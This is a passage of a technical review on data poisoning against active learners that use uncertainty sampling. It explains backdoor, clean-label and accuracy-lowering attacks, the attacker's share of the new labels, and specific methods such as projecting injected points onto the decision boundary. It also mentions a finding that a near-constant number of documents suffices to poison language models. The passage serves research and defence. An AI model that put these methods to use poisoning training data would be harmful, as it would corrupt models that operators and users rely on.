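# Data poisoning near the decision boundary in active learning

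## Active learning, uncertainty sampling and data poisoning

In active learning, the learner (a classifier's training program together with its current model) chooses which unlabelled examples a person will label, so that less labelling is needed. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. Most active learners request labels for the examples on which the current model is least certain. Those examples lie near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's two leading classes are equally likely. Someone who can supply unlabelled examples can therefore try to get them selected by placing them near this boundary.

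### The loop

Raw data often costs almost nothing to collect, but labelling it can take a long time or require an expert. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that labelling speech word by word takes about ten times as long as the recording itself, and labelling it phoneme by phoneme can take 400 times as long. It also reports that marking the people, organisations and relations in a simple newswire story can take half an hour or more, and that labelling gene and disease names in biomedical text usually requires a biologist with a doctorate.

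An active learner begins with a small labelled set and a large pool, meaning the unlabelled examples from which it can choose. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled set.
2. Score every example in the pool with a selection rule (many papers call this the acquisition function).
3. Send the top-scoring example, or a batch of them, to the labeller, the person or system that supplies the requested labels (often called the oracle).
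4. Add the newly labelled examples to the labelled set and retrain.

The loop ends when the labelling budget runs out or accuracy stops improving. For instance, *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a learner that selected 1% of the pool in each round until it reached its budget of 10%.

In the stream-based form, unlike the pool-based form described above, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to request a label or discard the example. It cannot rank an example against others that haven't arrived, so it may compare the example's score with a fixed threshold or make a random choice weighted by the score. This changes the attacker's task slightly. An injected point (an example the attacker has placed among the unlabelled data) must outscore most of a pool to be among the limited number selected for labelling, whereas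 in a stream with a fixed threshold it only has to exceed the threshold.

Settles also describes learners that generate their own examples, so an outsider would have no pool of examples to add to. But human labellers struggle with the generated examples. When Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten characters, many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol.

A learner that chooses which examples to label can need fewer labels. Suppose 1,000 examples lie along a line, with one class to the left of an unknown threshold and the other to the right. A learner that always requests the label in the middle of the undecided stretch halves that stretch each time, so ten labels are enough to find the threshold. Ten labels at random positions would leave roughly 170 examples undecided on average, because most of them fall far from the threshold, where earlier labels already determine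 the class.

Active selection also saves labels on real data, though the results are less tidy. Settles trained a classifier to tell baseball posts from hockey posts in a collection of 2,000 Usenet documents. After 30 labels, accuracy averaged over ten folds was 81% with active selection and 73% with random selection. His better-known illustration uses 400 artificial points from two bell-shaped clusters, where 30 labels gave 90% accuracy with active selection and 70% with random selection. That gap probably overstates the benefit. The cluster centres lie four standard deviations apart, so the best possible line would classify about 98% of points correctly, and 30 random labels would normally come much closer to that than 70%. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, the 1994 paper by Lewis and Gale that named uncertainty sampling, reported needing up to 500 times less manually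 labelled data on a newswire task, which is also a best case.

### Three ways to score uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling is any rule that selects the examples the current model is least sure about. Three uncertainty scores are common. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability the model gives to class $k$ for input $x$, and let $p_{(1)}(x)$ and $p_{(2)}(x)$ be the largest and second-largest of these probabilities.

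$$\text{Entropy:}\quad H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

$$\text{Margin:}\quad M(x) = p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x)$$

$$\text{Least confidence:}\quad L(x) = 1 - p_{(1)}(x)$$

The learner selects the example with the highest entropy, the smallest margin or the highest least-confidence score. The least-confidence score is the chance that the model's prediction is wrong, according to its own probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 nats, when one class has all the probability, to $\log K$ nats, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

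With two classes the three scores always agree, and for a linear classifier they amount to a ruler. Logistic regression computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and turns the result into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, for one of the classes. Both classes have probability 0.5 where $f(x) = 0$, so that line (a hyperplane in more dimensions) is the decision boundary. The distance from $x$ to it is

$$d(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_{(1)}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lVert w \rVert\, d(x)}}.$$

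The leading probability $p_{(1)}$ equals 0.5 on the boundary and rises with distance from it. Least confidence is $1 - p_{(1)}$, the margin is $2p_{(1)} - 1$, and the entropy falls as $p_{(1)}$ rises. Since $\lVert w \rVert$ is the same for every example in the pool, all three rules pick the example nearest the boundary.

A support vector machine sets its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. The learner can rank examples by their distance from that boundary without using probabilities, as Tong and Koller did in 2000. A neural network's boundary curves, and its probabilities depend on more than distance, so "near the boundary" usually means that the two highest class probabilities are close, not that the example is a short distance from the boundary in input space.

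With three or more classes the scores can disagree. Take two examples for which a model gives these predictions:

| Predicted probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.09 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Margin sampling selects the example with the tied prediction because its two leading classes are equally probable. Entropy and least confidence select the other example, because its entropy is close to the three-class maximum of 1.10 and its leading class has a probability of only 0.4. Only the tied example lies exactly on the decision boundary. A point placed on the boundary is therefore sure to score well under margin sampling, but under entropy it may rank below a point slightly off the boundary whose probability is spread over more classes. If an attacker could make a point with equal probabilities for all the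 classes, it would rank first under any of the three rules.

Settles suggests using entropy when the aim is well-calibrated probabilities (strictly, a low logarithmic loss), and the other two scores, especially margin, when the aim is fewer wrong classifications. Comparisons of the scores on unattacked data gave mixed results. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, lists criteria other than uncertainty that are used in practice, including picking the most outlying example, a random one, or the one most likely to belong to a category the operator cares about. Zhi and colleagues nevertheless describe uncertainty scores as the most widely adopted family, and most attacks on active learning target them.

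### Kinds of poisoning

Poisoning takes place during training, while evasion takes place afterwards, when an attacker alters an input so that the finished model misclassifies it, without changing the model. A spammer who disguises telltale words to get one message through is evading the filter, but if he sends messages so that the filter will train on them and misclassify later messages, he is poisoning it. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, where they call evasion "exploratory" and poisoning "causative". The distinction is somewhat less clear in a deployed active learner, since an input that arrives for classification today may be in the training set next month.

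Some attackers poison training data to lower a model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. Huang and colleagues built such an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter that scores messages by the words in them. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it starts to classify ordinary mail containing those words as spam too, and the user switches it off. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies these as "availability" attacks and notes that they are usually detectable because the drop in accuracy shows up in standard performance metrics.

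A backdoor is much harder to notice. It is learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that began this line of work, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choosing. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Inputs without the trigger get their normal predictions, so a test on clean data reveals nothing. The attacker does need to act twice, once to poison the training data and again to put the trigger on the inputs that he wants misclassified. Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. (NIST also has a category for targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction for a few chosen inputs and needs no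 trigger.)

Poisoning attacks also differ in how the injected points are labeled. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, the attacker copies a point from one class, gives it the label of the other, and then moves it step by step in whatever direction most increases the model's error on a separate validation set. In a clean-label attack, every injected point receives its correct label. For a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds a faint trigger only to images that belong to the target class, so a person still labels them correctly. The model, however, can learn to treat the trigger as evidence for the class and later assign other images with the trigger to that class. NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels, but considers the clean-label kind the more realistic threat.

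All of these attacks are harder to carry out against an active learner, because an injected point enters training only if the learner selects it for labelling. The selection rate is the share of injected points that the learner selects.

### What the attacker can see

Studies of these attacks usually assume one of three levels of access. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters. The attacker in *Adversarial Learning* (2017) has white-box access and also knows the labelled set, the pool and the current boundary of the support vector machine. A grey-box attacker sees only the confidence scores that the model returns for inputs he submits, and a black-box attacker sees only the predicted labels.

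Attackers targeting uncertainty sampling lose the most capability when their access drops from grey-box to black-box. Entropy, margin and least confidence are all functions of the predicted probabilities, so an attacker who receives all the probabilities can calculate any candidate point's exact score without knowing the model's internals. An attacker who receives only labels learns which side of the boundary a point is on and has to find the boundary by trial and error.

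Other authors use these terms differently. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything between full knowledge and almost none, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Its black-box attacker may be able to query the model and get confidence scores. A "black-box" attacker in one paper can therefore have the same access as a "grey-box" attacker in another.

### Who can put data in the pool

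Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but may well be able to add new data to it. For example, malware collectors gather samples from web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks), where malware writers can leave samples. People can also supply data by sending email to a filtered inbox or uploading images to a site that screens them with a classifier. Zhi and colleagues design their attack for an attacker who can modify some of the new data arriving for a deployed model but has no access to its original training data.

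An outsider has limited control over the data he contributes. The sender of an email writes all of its text but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time. A source of network traffic can add traffic but cannot delay or remove anyone else's. This limited control can be enough to poison a model. Huang and colleagues poisoned a detector of denial-of-service attacks by adding meaningless traffic while it trained. An attacker who could observe only his own entry point into the network, and who raised average traffic on the links by 10%, then escaped detection 28% of the time, compared with 3.67% without the poisoning.

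That detector used no labels. Where a system does use them, the outsider seldom gets to choose them, because other people assign them after he has submitted his data. In malware detection, for example, anyone may submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from anti-virus signatures or some other external method. An outsider who wants a false label therefore has to trick the labeller. Huang and colleagues judged it unrealistic to expect users to mark spam as legitimate, but thought they might well mark a legitimate message as spam if someone had scrambled it and added spam-like elements. Web-based email is an exception, because the users who label messages by clicking the "spam" button may include the attackers.

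An attacker can also exploit the mistakes that honest labellers make without being tricked. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* describes an attack that adds points on the current decision boundary and succeeds if the labeller's answers for those points are somewhat noisy.

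## Why uncertainty sampling admits so many injected points

An attack on uncertainty sampling works only if five premises all hold:

1. The attacker can add examples to the pool.
2. He can tell, at least roughly, where the decision boundary lies.
3. The learner selects the points that he places near it.
4. Once the labeller has labelled those points, they change the model in the way he wants.
5. The change survives the later rounds of labelling.

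The first premise is the easiest to grant, since many systems collect their pool from outsiders. The second is much harder to satisfy. *Adversarial Learning* criticises an earlier attack on a support vector machine for assuming that the attacker knows the exact boundary after every round. An attacker without inside access would have to probe the system again in the short time between rounds. That attack also used examples with only two features. The number of probes required grows with the number of features, and a document or an image can have tens or hundreds of thousands.

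Even when an attacker knows the boundary, the injected points must compete for selection with clean examples that lie close to it. In a backdoor attack, adding the trigger to an image can also make the model more certain about it. Zhi and colleagues therefore adjusted each injected image until its entropy was high again. In one of their experiments, a learner using entropy selected 23.8% of the injected images in the first round without this adjustment and 89.4% with it.

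The fourth premise depends partly on the labeller. *Adversarial Learning* points out that people who can't confidently classify an example may reject it, so it never enters training. If they do label it, the label may be correct or incorrect, and an attacker can lower accuracy either way.

Whether the harm lasts probably depends on its kind. If poisoning pushes the boundary into one class's region, most of the clean examples nearest the boundary will belong to that class. The learner requests their labels next, and the correct labels push the boundary back. The attack may then only increase the number of labels the learner needs to reach the same accuracy. Clean examples don't contain a backdoor's trigger, however, so labeling them doesn't correct the backdoor. In the experiment with the 89.4% selection rate, the learner selected almost no more injected images after the first round, yet the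 trigger still worked on 43.7% of test inputs after the tenth.

### The attacker's share of the new labels

Let the pool contain $N$ examples, of which a fraction $e$ are injected points. The learner labels a fraction $b$ of the pool, and the selection rate is $s$. The learner then labels $bN$ examples, including $esN$ injected points, so the attacker's share of the new labels is

$$q = \frac{esN}{bN} = \frac{es}{b}.$$

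Under random selection, every example has the same chance $b$ of being chosen, so the attacker's expected share of the labels is $e$, the same as his share of the pool. Uncertainty sampling multiplies that share by $s/b$.

Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, the multiplier cannot exceed $1/b$. A learner that labels 1% of its pool can give the attacker up to a hundred times his share of the pool, while one that labels half of its pool can at most double it. People use active learning in order to keep $b$ small, so the learners that save the most labelling are also the ones that can give an attacker the largest advantage. (The share $q$ can't exceed 1 either. If there are more injected points than labels, some of them must go unselected.)

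Zhi and colleagues' experiment shows how large the effect can be. They built their pool from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, so injecting 0.5% means adding 50 images. The learner labelled 100 images in each of ten rounds. The selection rates below are theirs, and the shares are calculated from the formula.

| Selection rule and injected images | Selection rate, first round | Share of first 100 labels | Selection rate, all ten rounds | Share of all 1,000 labels |
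|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8% | 0.4% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| Entropy, images not adjusted | 23.8% | 11.9% | 29.1% | 1.5% |
| Entropy, images adjusted | 89.4% | 44.7% | 89.4% | 4.5% |

About 45 of the first 100 labels go to injected images, although these make up only one in 200 of the pool. The share falls to about 4.5% over the full budget, because only about five injected images remain and almost all of the other 900 labels go to clean ones. An attacker who can keep adding points can keep the share high. In the earlier attack that *Adversarial Learning* criticises, the attacker adds one point in every round, designed so that the learner will select it. If the learner requests one label per round, the injected points can receive every label.

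These are shares of the new labels only. If the model already has a labelled training set of $n_0$ examples and retrains on everything, the attacker's share of the whole is

$$\frac{esN}{n_0 + bN}.$$

The model in this experiment had already learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Counted together with those, the 45 selected images would make up only 0.09% of the training data after the first round. Their actual influence on the model is hard to state exactly, because the learner continued from the previous round's parameters instead of training from scratch. A learner that starts with a few dozen labels has almost no other data to dilute the injected points. Dilution doesn't change the comparison with random selection, since it shrinks both shares by the same factor.

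For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) cites a large-scale study by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning language models of very different sizes took a nearly constant number of malicious documents. Image classifiers may not behave the same way. If they do, the existing training set protects the model much less than the figure of 0.09% suggests, and the relevant comparison is between the 45 images that the entropy rule admits and the four or so that random selection admits over all ten rounds.

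In the paper's analysis of a linear model, the trigger strength required for a given attack success rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned fraction of the training data. Switching from random to entropy selection raises the attacker's share of the 1,000 labels about tenfold, so by this rule the attacker needs a trigger only roughly a third as strong. At every poisoned fraction, attacks on the paper's neural networks required a weaker trigger than the linear analysis predicts. A weaker trigger is useful to an attacker whose images have to get past a human labeller.

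### Being selected and doing damage

The formula gives the number of injected points that enter training but not the harm each one does. The total harm is roughly the number of points selected multiplied by the average harm per selected point. In ordinary training, the model trains on all the data supplied, so attackers can concentrate on harm, and many choose points far from the boundary.

The clearest comparison comes from Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), who measured in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* how many labels of existing training examples an attacker had to flip before the classifier did no better than guessing. They flipped the examples nearest to the boundary first, the furthest first, or a random selection, and also tested an optimised attack that accounts for how the classifier will respond to the flips. The table averages their results over ten data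 sets, with 200 training examples in each. The linear classifier has a straight boundary, and the one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel has a curved one.

| Examples flipped | Linear classifier | RBF classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest first | 71% | 63% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest first | 28% | 17% |
| Optimised | 27% | 11% |

Flipping the nearest examples first was worse for the attacker than flipping at random in all 60 combinations of data set, classifier and training-set size that Xiao and colleagues report. Furthest-first flips beat nearest-first flips in 59 of the 60. They attribute the weakness of nearest-first flips to how their support vector machines are trained, which allows some training errors in exchange for a wider gap between the classes. An example just on the wrong side of the boundary adds little to the total error, so it does little to shift the boundary.

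Later attacks follow the same logic. Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, train substitute models to estimate each example's distance from the boundary and then flip the labels of the most distant ones. On the Iris data set (150 flowers of three species), poisoning 15% of the data reduced a naive Bayes classifier's accuracy by 56% and a decision tree's by 12%. These results show that flipping distant labels does harm, but not that flipping nearby ones would do less, so the results of Xiao and colleagues are better evidence for that comparison.

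Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Active Poisoning*, borrow active learning's idea of ranking examples by uncertainty and reverse it. Their attacker publishes recordings of brain signals for others to train on, after adding a trigger to some of them and changing their labels to a target class. One of their methods chooses the recordings on which a model has the lowest entropy. They argue that relabelling a confidently classified recording should distort the boundary more, and that a trigger that can override a confident prediction should also override a doubtful one. As a group, their selection methods achieved a higher attack success rate than choosing recordings at random.

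All three of these attacks change labels, whereas an outsider attacking an active learner usually adds new examples and leaves the labelling to others. *Active Poisoning* also includes a formula that helps to bridge the gap. For logistic regression, the change that one labelled example makes to the model in a training step is roughly proportional to

$$(p - y)\,x,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to class 1, and $y$ is 1 if the example's label is class 1 and 0 if it is not. On the boundary $p = 0.5$, so the size of the change is $0.5\,\lVert x \rVert$ whichever label the example receives. Now take a distant example that belongs to class 1 and for which $p = 0.98$. A false label gives a change of $0.98\,\lVert x \rVert$, and a true label gives only $0.02\,\lVert x \rVert$.

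If the inputs are of similar length, an attacker who expects false labels therefore loses about half of the effect per point by placing points at the boundary instead of far from it. In return, the chance that the learner selects each point can rise from almost zero to almost one. This greatly helps the attacker under uncertainty sampling, but in ordinary training it only weakens the attack, because the distant points would have been included anyway.

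With true labels the formula is less clear-cut, because a point on the boundary has both a larger effect than a distant one and a better chance of selection. Zhi and colleagues, whose injected images all kept their true labels, ran a comparison that helps to separate these two advantages. When the learner selected at random, raising the images' entropy could not help to get them selected, and the attack success rate rose only from 14.6% to 16.4%. When the learner selected by entropy, the same adjustment raised the rate from 29.7% to 43.7%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from getting more images selected. The test is weak, however, because random selection admitted only about four of the 50 images, and the attacker started from fairly uncertain images in both cases.

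Closeness to the boundary therefore matters mainly because it gets a point into the training set. Some researchers who study ordinary training would disagree. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) compares poison selection to active learning and treats examples near the boundary as especially informative. But the theory it draws on concerns how many labels an honest learner needs, not how much damage a poisoned example does.

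A single injected point may be both likely to be selected and very damaging. With a linear classifier, a point can lie exactly on the boundary and still be far beyond all the clean data, in a direction parallel to the boundary. The learner would rank it first, and its large $\lVert x \rVert$ would give it a large effect on the model. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) gives a two-feature example from ordinary training, in which the attacker may place one point anywhere in a square. The most damaging position is on the edge of the square, and a point there visibly shifts the boundary. The paper also finds that such points are easy to remove by checking for outliers before training, so the attacker has to stay close enough to the clean data to avoid detection.

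## Attacks on overall accuracy, with and without labelling mistakes

To lower a model's overall accuracy, an attacker needs the learner to select his points, and training on those points with the labels they receive must make the model worse. Someone else assigns the labels, so the attack's success depends heavily on whether they are correct.

The simplest case is a learner with one threshold to find. Suppose the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.30 and class B above it. The learner treats every label as final. It has seen an A at 0.2 and a B at 0.6, so it puts its boundary halfway between them, at 0.4. The attacker injects a point at 0.4, and the learner selects it.

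The correct label is B. It narrows the undecided range from 0.2–0.6 to 0.2–0.4 and moves the boundary to 0.3, which happens to be the true threshold. In this case, the attacker's point is the best query the learner could have made. If the labeller mistakenly answers A, the learner searches for the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. It requests labels at 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425, gets a B each time, and settles at 0.4. It then misclassifies everything between 0.30 and 0.40, a lasting error of 0.10.

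The error lasts because uncertainty sampling requests no more labels between 0.30 and 0.40, where the learner already infers from the false label that every example is an A. A learner that picked examples at random would draw about one in ten from that interval, and each B there would contradict the false A.

The attacker could do more damage with a false label further to the right, because a false A at position $x$ leaves an error of $x - 0.30$. But a point at 0.55 is well away from the current boundary, so the learner will usually select clean examples first, and a competent labeller is less likely to mislabel it.

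A correct label can also temporarily increase the error. If the true threshold were 0.39, a label of B at 0.4 would move the boundary from 0.4 to 0.3 and raise the error from 0.01 to 0.09. The largest possible error would still halve, from 0.2 to 0.1, and the next few labels would remove most of the remaining error.

### How a correct label can mislead

With one feature, the boundary is a single point, so the attacker can inject a point exactly on it in only one place. With two features, the boundary is a line, and he can choose any position along it.

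In a simple example, two bell-shaped clusters have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. The best boundary is the vertical axis, which misclassifies 2.3% of examples. A support vector machine trained on one correctly labelled point at each centre learns this boundary. The attacker then injects a point near $(0, 2)$, just to the right of the axis, and the labeller correctly assigns it to the right-hand class. Because the support vector machine maximises the gap between the boundary and the nearest points on both sides, its boundary rotates by 45 degrees to the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. The error rises to 7.9%, although all three labels are correct.

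A point at $(0, 0)$ with the same label pushes the boundary sideways to $x_1 = -1$, for an error of 8.0%. A point at $(0, 6)$ turns the boundary by only 18 degrees, for an error of 2.9%. These figures are for a machine that allows no training errors, and the boundary would move less if the machine tolerated some. Labels for clean examples near the new boundary will also tend to push it back, so the attacker has to keep injecting points. He can choose each new position to suit the labels collected so far.

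*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) analyses how much correctly labelled points can mislead a learner in general. The attacker adds any number of these points to a random clean training set to get one particular test input misclassified. The harm is measured as the share of test inputs for which the attacker could succeed. With a threshold classifier the share is small, because the attacker can only affect inputs in the stretch that the clean labels leave undecided. With linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, no number of clean examples guarantees a small share if the classes can come arbitrarily close together. A gap between the classes makes a guarantee possible, but the number of clean examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a support vector machine, this exponential growth occurs even when the gap is large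 and the attacker may add only one point.

One-dimensional problems can be vulnerable too. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, every input between 0 and 1 is negative, but the learner predicts "positive" on the longest stretch that contains no labelled example. An attacker who wants a certain input classified as positive adds correctly labelled negatives everywhere else, until the gap around that input is the longest one left. He can do this for any input outside the training set. He can do almost nothing against a learner that predicts the shortest positive interval consistent with its labels. The attack's success therefore depends partly on what the learner predicts where it has no labels.

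Making a learner misclassify one chosen input is much easier than making it inaccurate overall. Blum and colleagues point out that if some classifier available to the learner is right everywhere, any learner that fits all its labels has an error of at most roughly $d/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of random clean examples and $d$ measures how flexible the set of available classifiers is. Injecting correctly labelled points can't raise this limit.

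The limit depends on the number of random clean labels, and an active learner may have only ten or twenty of those before its selection rule starts choosing which points to label. With so few, the limit is too loose to be useful. Blum and colleagues also show that if the attacker may add at most $t$ points, the number of clean examples needed grows almost in proportion to $t$. If an active learner selects one injected point per round, $t$ grows with every label while the random sample stays the same size.

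### Wasted labels in a naive Bayes learner

The earliest attack of this kind covered here targets the labelling budget. *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2012), written with intrusion detection and spam filtering in mind, describes the contest between attacker and learner as a game. It proposes an adding attack and a deleting attack, which change the examples the learner can choose from. In the experiments, both attacks reduced the sampling efficiency of a naive Bayes learner, so it benefited less from its labels than it should have.

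A naive Bayes classifier adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent within a class. In a spam filter the features are words, and the boundary is where the evidence for spam and for ordinary mail cancels out. An attacker can easily write a message close to the boundary by mixing suspicious and innocent words in the right proportions. If a person then correctly marks the message as spam, the innocent words start to count as evidence of spam in later mail, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Such messages can therefore lower a naive Bayes learner's accuracy even when they are labelled correctly, as well as waste labels.

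If a share $q$ of the labels goes to injected points that don't help the learner, the learner needs $1/(1-q)$ times as many labels to get the same number of useful ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, that would mean 1.8 times the labelling work for the first hundred labels, but only about 5% more over the whole budget. Wasted labels are therefore mostly a minor problem if the attacker can't keep adding points.

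Deleting pool examples can also cause lasting error. If the attacker in the threshold example removed every pool example between 0.2 and 0.6, the learner could never narrow down where the boundary lies within that range. Its boundary would stay at 0.4, with the same lasting error of 0.10 that the false label caused, even though every label would be correct. However, the attacker would have to remove 40% of the pool, and an outsider usually can't remove other people's data but can withhold their own. For instance, a malware writer might avoid releasing the samples that would most improve a detector.

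### The attack that needs false labels

Two years later, in *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argued that security systems need active learning more than most systems do, because attackers keep changing their tactics and each change calls for new labels. What they called an open problem paper describes the weaknesses that active learning introduces or worsens, and proposes a software testbed, SALT, for studying them.

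It also contains the support vector machine attack mentioned earlier, in which the attacker chooses each injected point so that labelling it will lower accuracy the most. The later *Adversarial Learning*, which is easily confused with this paper but has a different Miller as first author, tries to improve on the attack. *Adversarial Learning* objects that the attack depends on a labeller who may give the wrong answer, rather than one who follows the best possible classification rule or answers at random according to the true probability of each class. It adds that the original paper doesn't state this very clearly, and that frequent mislabelling isn't realistic.

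The objection seems right to me if the labeller is honest and reasonably good, and the two clusters from the example above show why.

At a distance $x_1$ to the right of the true boundary, the odds in favour of the right-hand class are $e^{4x_1}$ to 1. A labeller who chose labels at random with these odds would give the less likely label 40% of the time at a distance of 0.1, 12% of the time at 0.5 and 1.8% of the time at 1. In the threshold example, the lasting error equalled the distance between the false label and the true threshold. Honest mistakes therefore occur mainly near the boundary, where they do little harm.

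The attack works better when labels come from people or systems with an incentive to mislabel, such as webmail users, some of whom are spammers. An attacker who can get false labels far from the true boundary doesn't need the subtler method described next.

### Injecting the least useful point

*Adversarial Learning* replaces the labeller who makes mistakes with one who follows a fixed, sensible rule. The learner is a linear support vector machine that requests the label of the example nearest its boundary, then retrains before requesting the next. In each round, the attacker chooses one point in two steps and adds it to the pool.

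He starts by moving a copy of every example, labelled or not, straight onto the current boundary. For an example $x$ and a classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the copy is

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

This gives him around 200 candidates, all of them as uncertain as a point can be. Then he works out how useful each candidate would be to the learner, and injects the least useful one. The measure of usefulness is

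$$U(x_i) = \sum_{y_i} p(y_i \mid x_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\Bigg(\sum_{j \in L \cup \{i\}} p'(y_j \mid x_j) + \sum_{j \in P \setminus \{i\}} \sum_{y_j} p(y_j \mid x_j)\,p'(y_j \mid x_j)\Bigg).$$

Here $L$ is the labelled set, $P$ is the pool and $N$ is the total number of examples in the two. The current model's probabilities are $p$, and $p'$ are the probabilities after retraining with $x_i$ and a supposed label $y_i$. The first inner sum adds the probabilities that the retrained model gives to the known labels. Pool examples have no labels, so the second sum uses the current model's predictions instead. The whole score estimates the retrained model's average accuracy.

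On the boundary both labels have a probability of 0.5, so the attacker weights them equally and doesn't need to know which one the labeller will give or what the true classes look like. He still needs white-box access and the learner's data.

The first test used the two clusters from the example above, with 105 examples per class. The learner started with five labels per class and used another five per class to turn its scores into probabilities. The remaining 190 examples formed the pool. The labeller classified every point by which side of the vertical axis it was on. In a single trial, the injected points had visibly tilted the boundary after nine queries. Over ten trials, the attack raised the test error for about the first 15 queries, after which the learner recovered and reached a good boundary.

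The learner recovered even though it selected the attacker's point every time. Apart from its first ten labels, it learned the boundary entirely from points the attacker had chosen to be useless. *Adversarial Learning* suggests that the learner recovered because, once the boundary is nearly right, correctly labelled points on it help to refine it. The threshold learner gained from the correct label at 0.4 in the same way. The paper adds that mislabelling would probably make the damage last.

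The set-up made the learner's task easier in one way. The labeller always labelled examples by which side of the axis they fell on, so one straight line could fit all the labels. Real examples from these clusters would sometimes fall on the wrong side, and then no straight line would fit every label.

The second test used scanned handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and the task was to tell 5s from 6s. Each image has 784 pixels, and so 784 features. The numbers of examples were the same, with 918 other images for testing. The learner again selected the injected point in every round, and this time the attack delayed learning much more. Without the attack uncertainty sampling was the best of the selection rules in the study, and with it the worst. (Mixing in another rule blunted the attack.)

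The number of features probably explains much of the difference. A line in the plane has only an angle and a position, so even badly chosen points soon determine it. A boundary in 784 dimensions can turn in hundreds of independent directions, and the attacker can keep choosing points that reveal little about the directions that matter for real digits. This fits Blum and colleagues' result that the clean data needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, though their attacker targets single inputs, not overall accuracy. It also suggests that the mild result on the clusters is a poor guide to results on images or text.

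### What label should a blend get?

In the digit experiment, moving an image of a 5 onto the boundary means adding or subtracting a faint picture of the classifier's weights, and some of the results look like a 5 and a 6 laid over each other. The claim that the attack works without labelling mistakes depends on such an image having a correct label, a difficulty that doesn't arise with the clusters.

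In *Adversarial Learning*, another support vector machine, trained on the entire data set, supplied the labels. A straight boundary separates all the 5s from all the 6s, so this machine labels every genuine digit correctly. The paper argues that the machine's labels for the blends are at least objective. They are consistent, but nothing determines whether a particular blend is a 5 that is comparable to the clusters' known distribution, which made one class more likely at each point.

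One could also give the blend the label of the digit it came from, as clean-label attacks usually do, but some of these labels would contradict the reference machine. Another option is to ask people, though their answers may not match the mixing proportions. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) asked people how probable they thought each class was for images made by blending two others, a common way of creating extra training data. The answers partly followed the mixing proportions (a correlation of 0.52), but people put 38.3% of the probability on classes that were not in the blend. A labeller who may answer only "5" or "6" can't choose another class, but may well be guessing.

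There is some evidence that the choice of labeller affects how well the learner performs. *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) compared a human labeller with a support vector machine on three tasks, including telling handwritten 0s from 8s. After ten queries, the classifiers trained on the machine's labels did better. According to the paper, those labels suited the learner perfectly because it was also a support vector machine.

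The digit experiment has the same match between labeller and learner. Its labels all agree with one straight boundary, which the learner can represent, so the learner should eventually recover. Human labels for the same blends would probably contradict one another and might delay recovery for longer. But a person who refuses to label a smudge stops the attack after one wasted query. The experiment doesn't show which would happen more often, so it is weaker evidence than the clusters for the claim that correct labels are enough.

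### Collisions in a pre-trained network

An attacker can avoid the problem of blends by using images that look ordinary to a person but leave the model uncertain. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, found a way to make such images when the learner builds on a network that someone else has trained.

People with few labels often use a pre-trained network, or feature extractor, to turn each input into a list of numbers that describe its content. They keep the network's parameters fixed and train only a small classifier, the head, on those numbers. For images, Müller and Böttinger used ResNet50, a public network that produces 2,048 features, and for sound they used a similar network called YAMNet.

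The attacker can add examples to the pool but can't change any labels. He knows which feature extractor the learner uses, which is plausible when the popular ones are free to download. He knows neither the head nor the selection rule. For each image $x$ he looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

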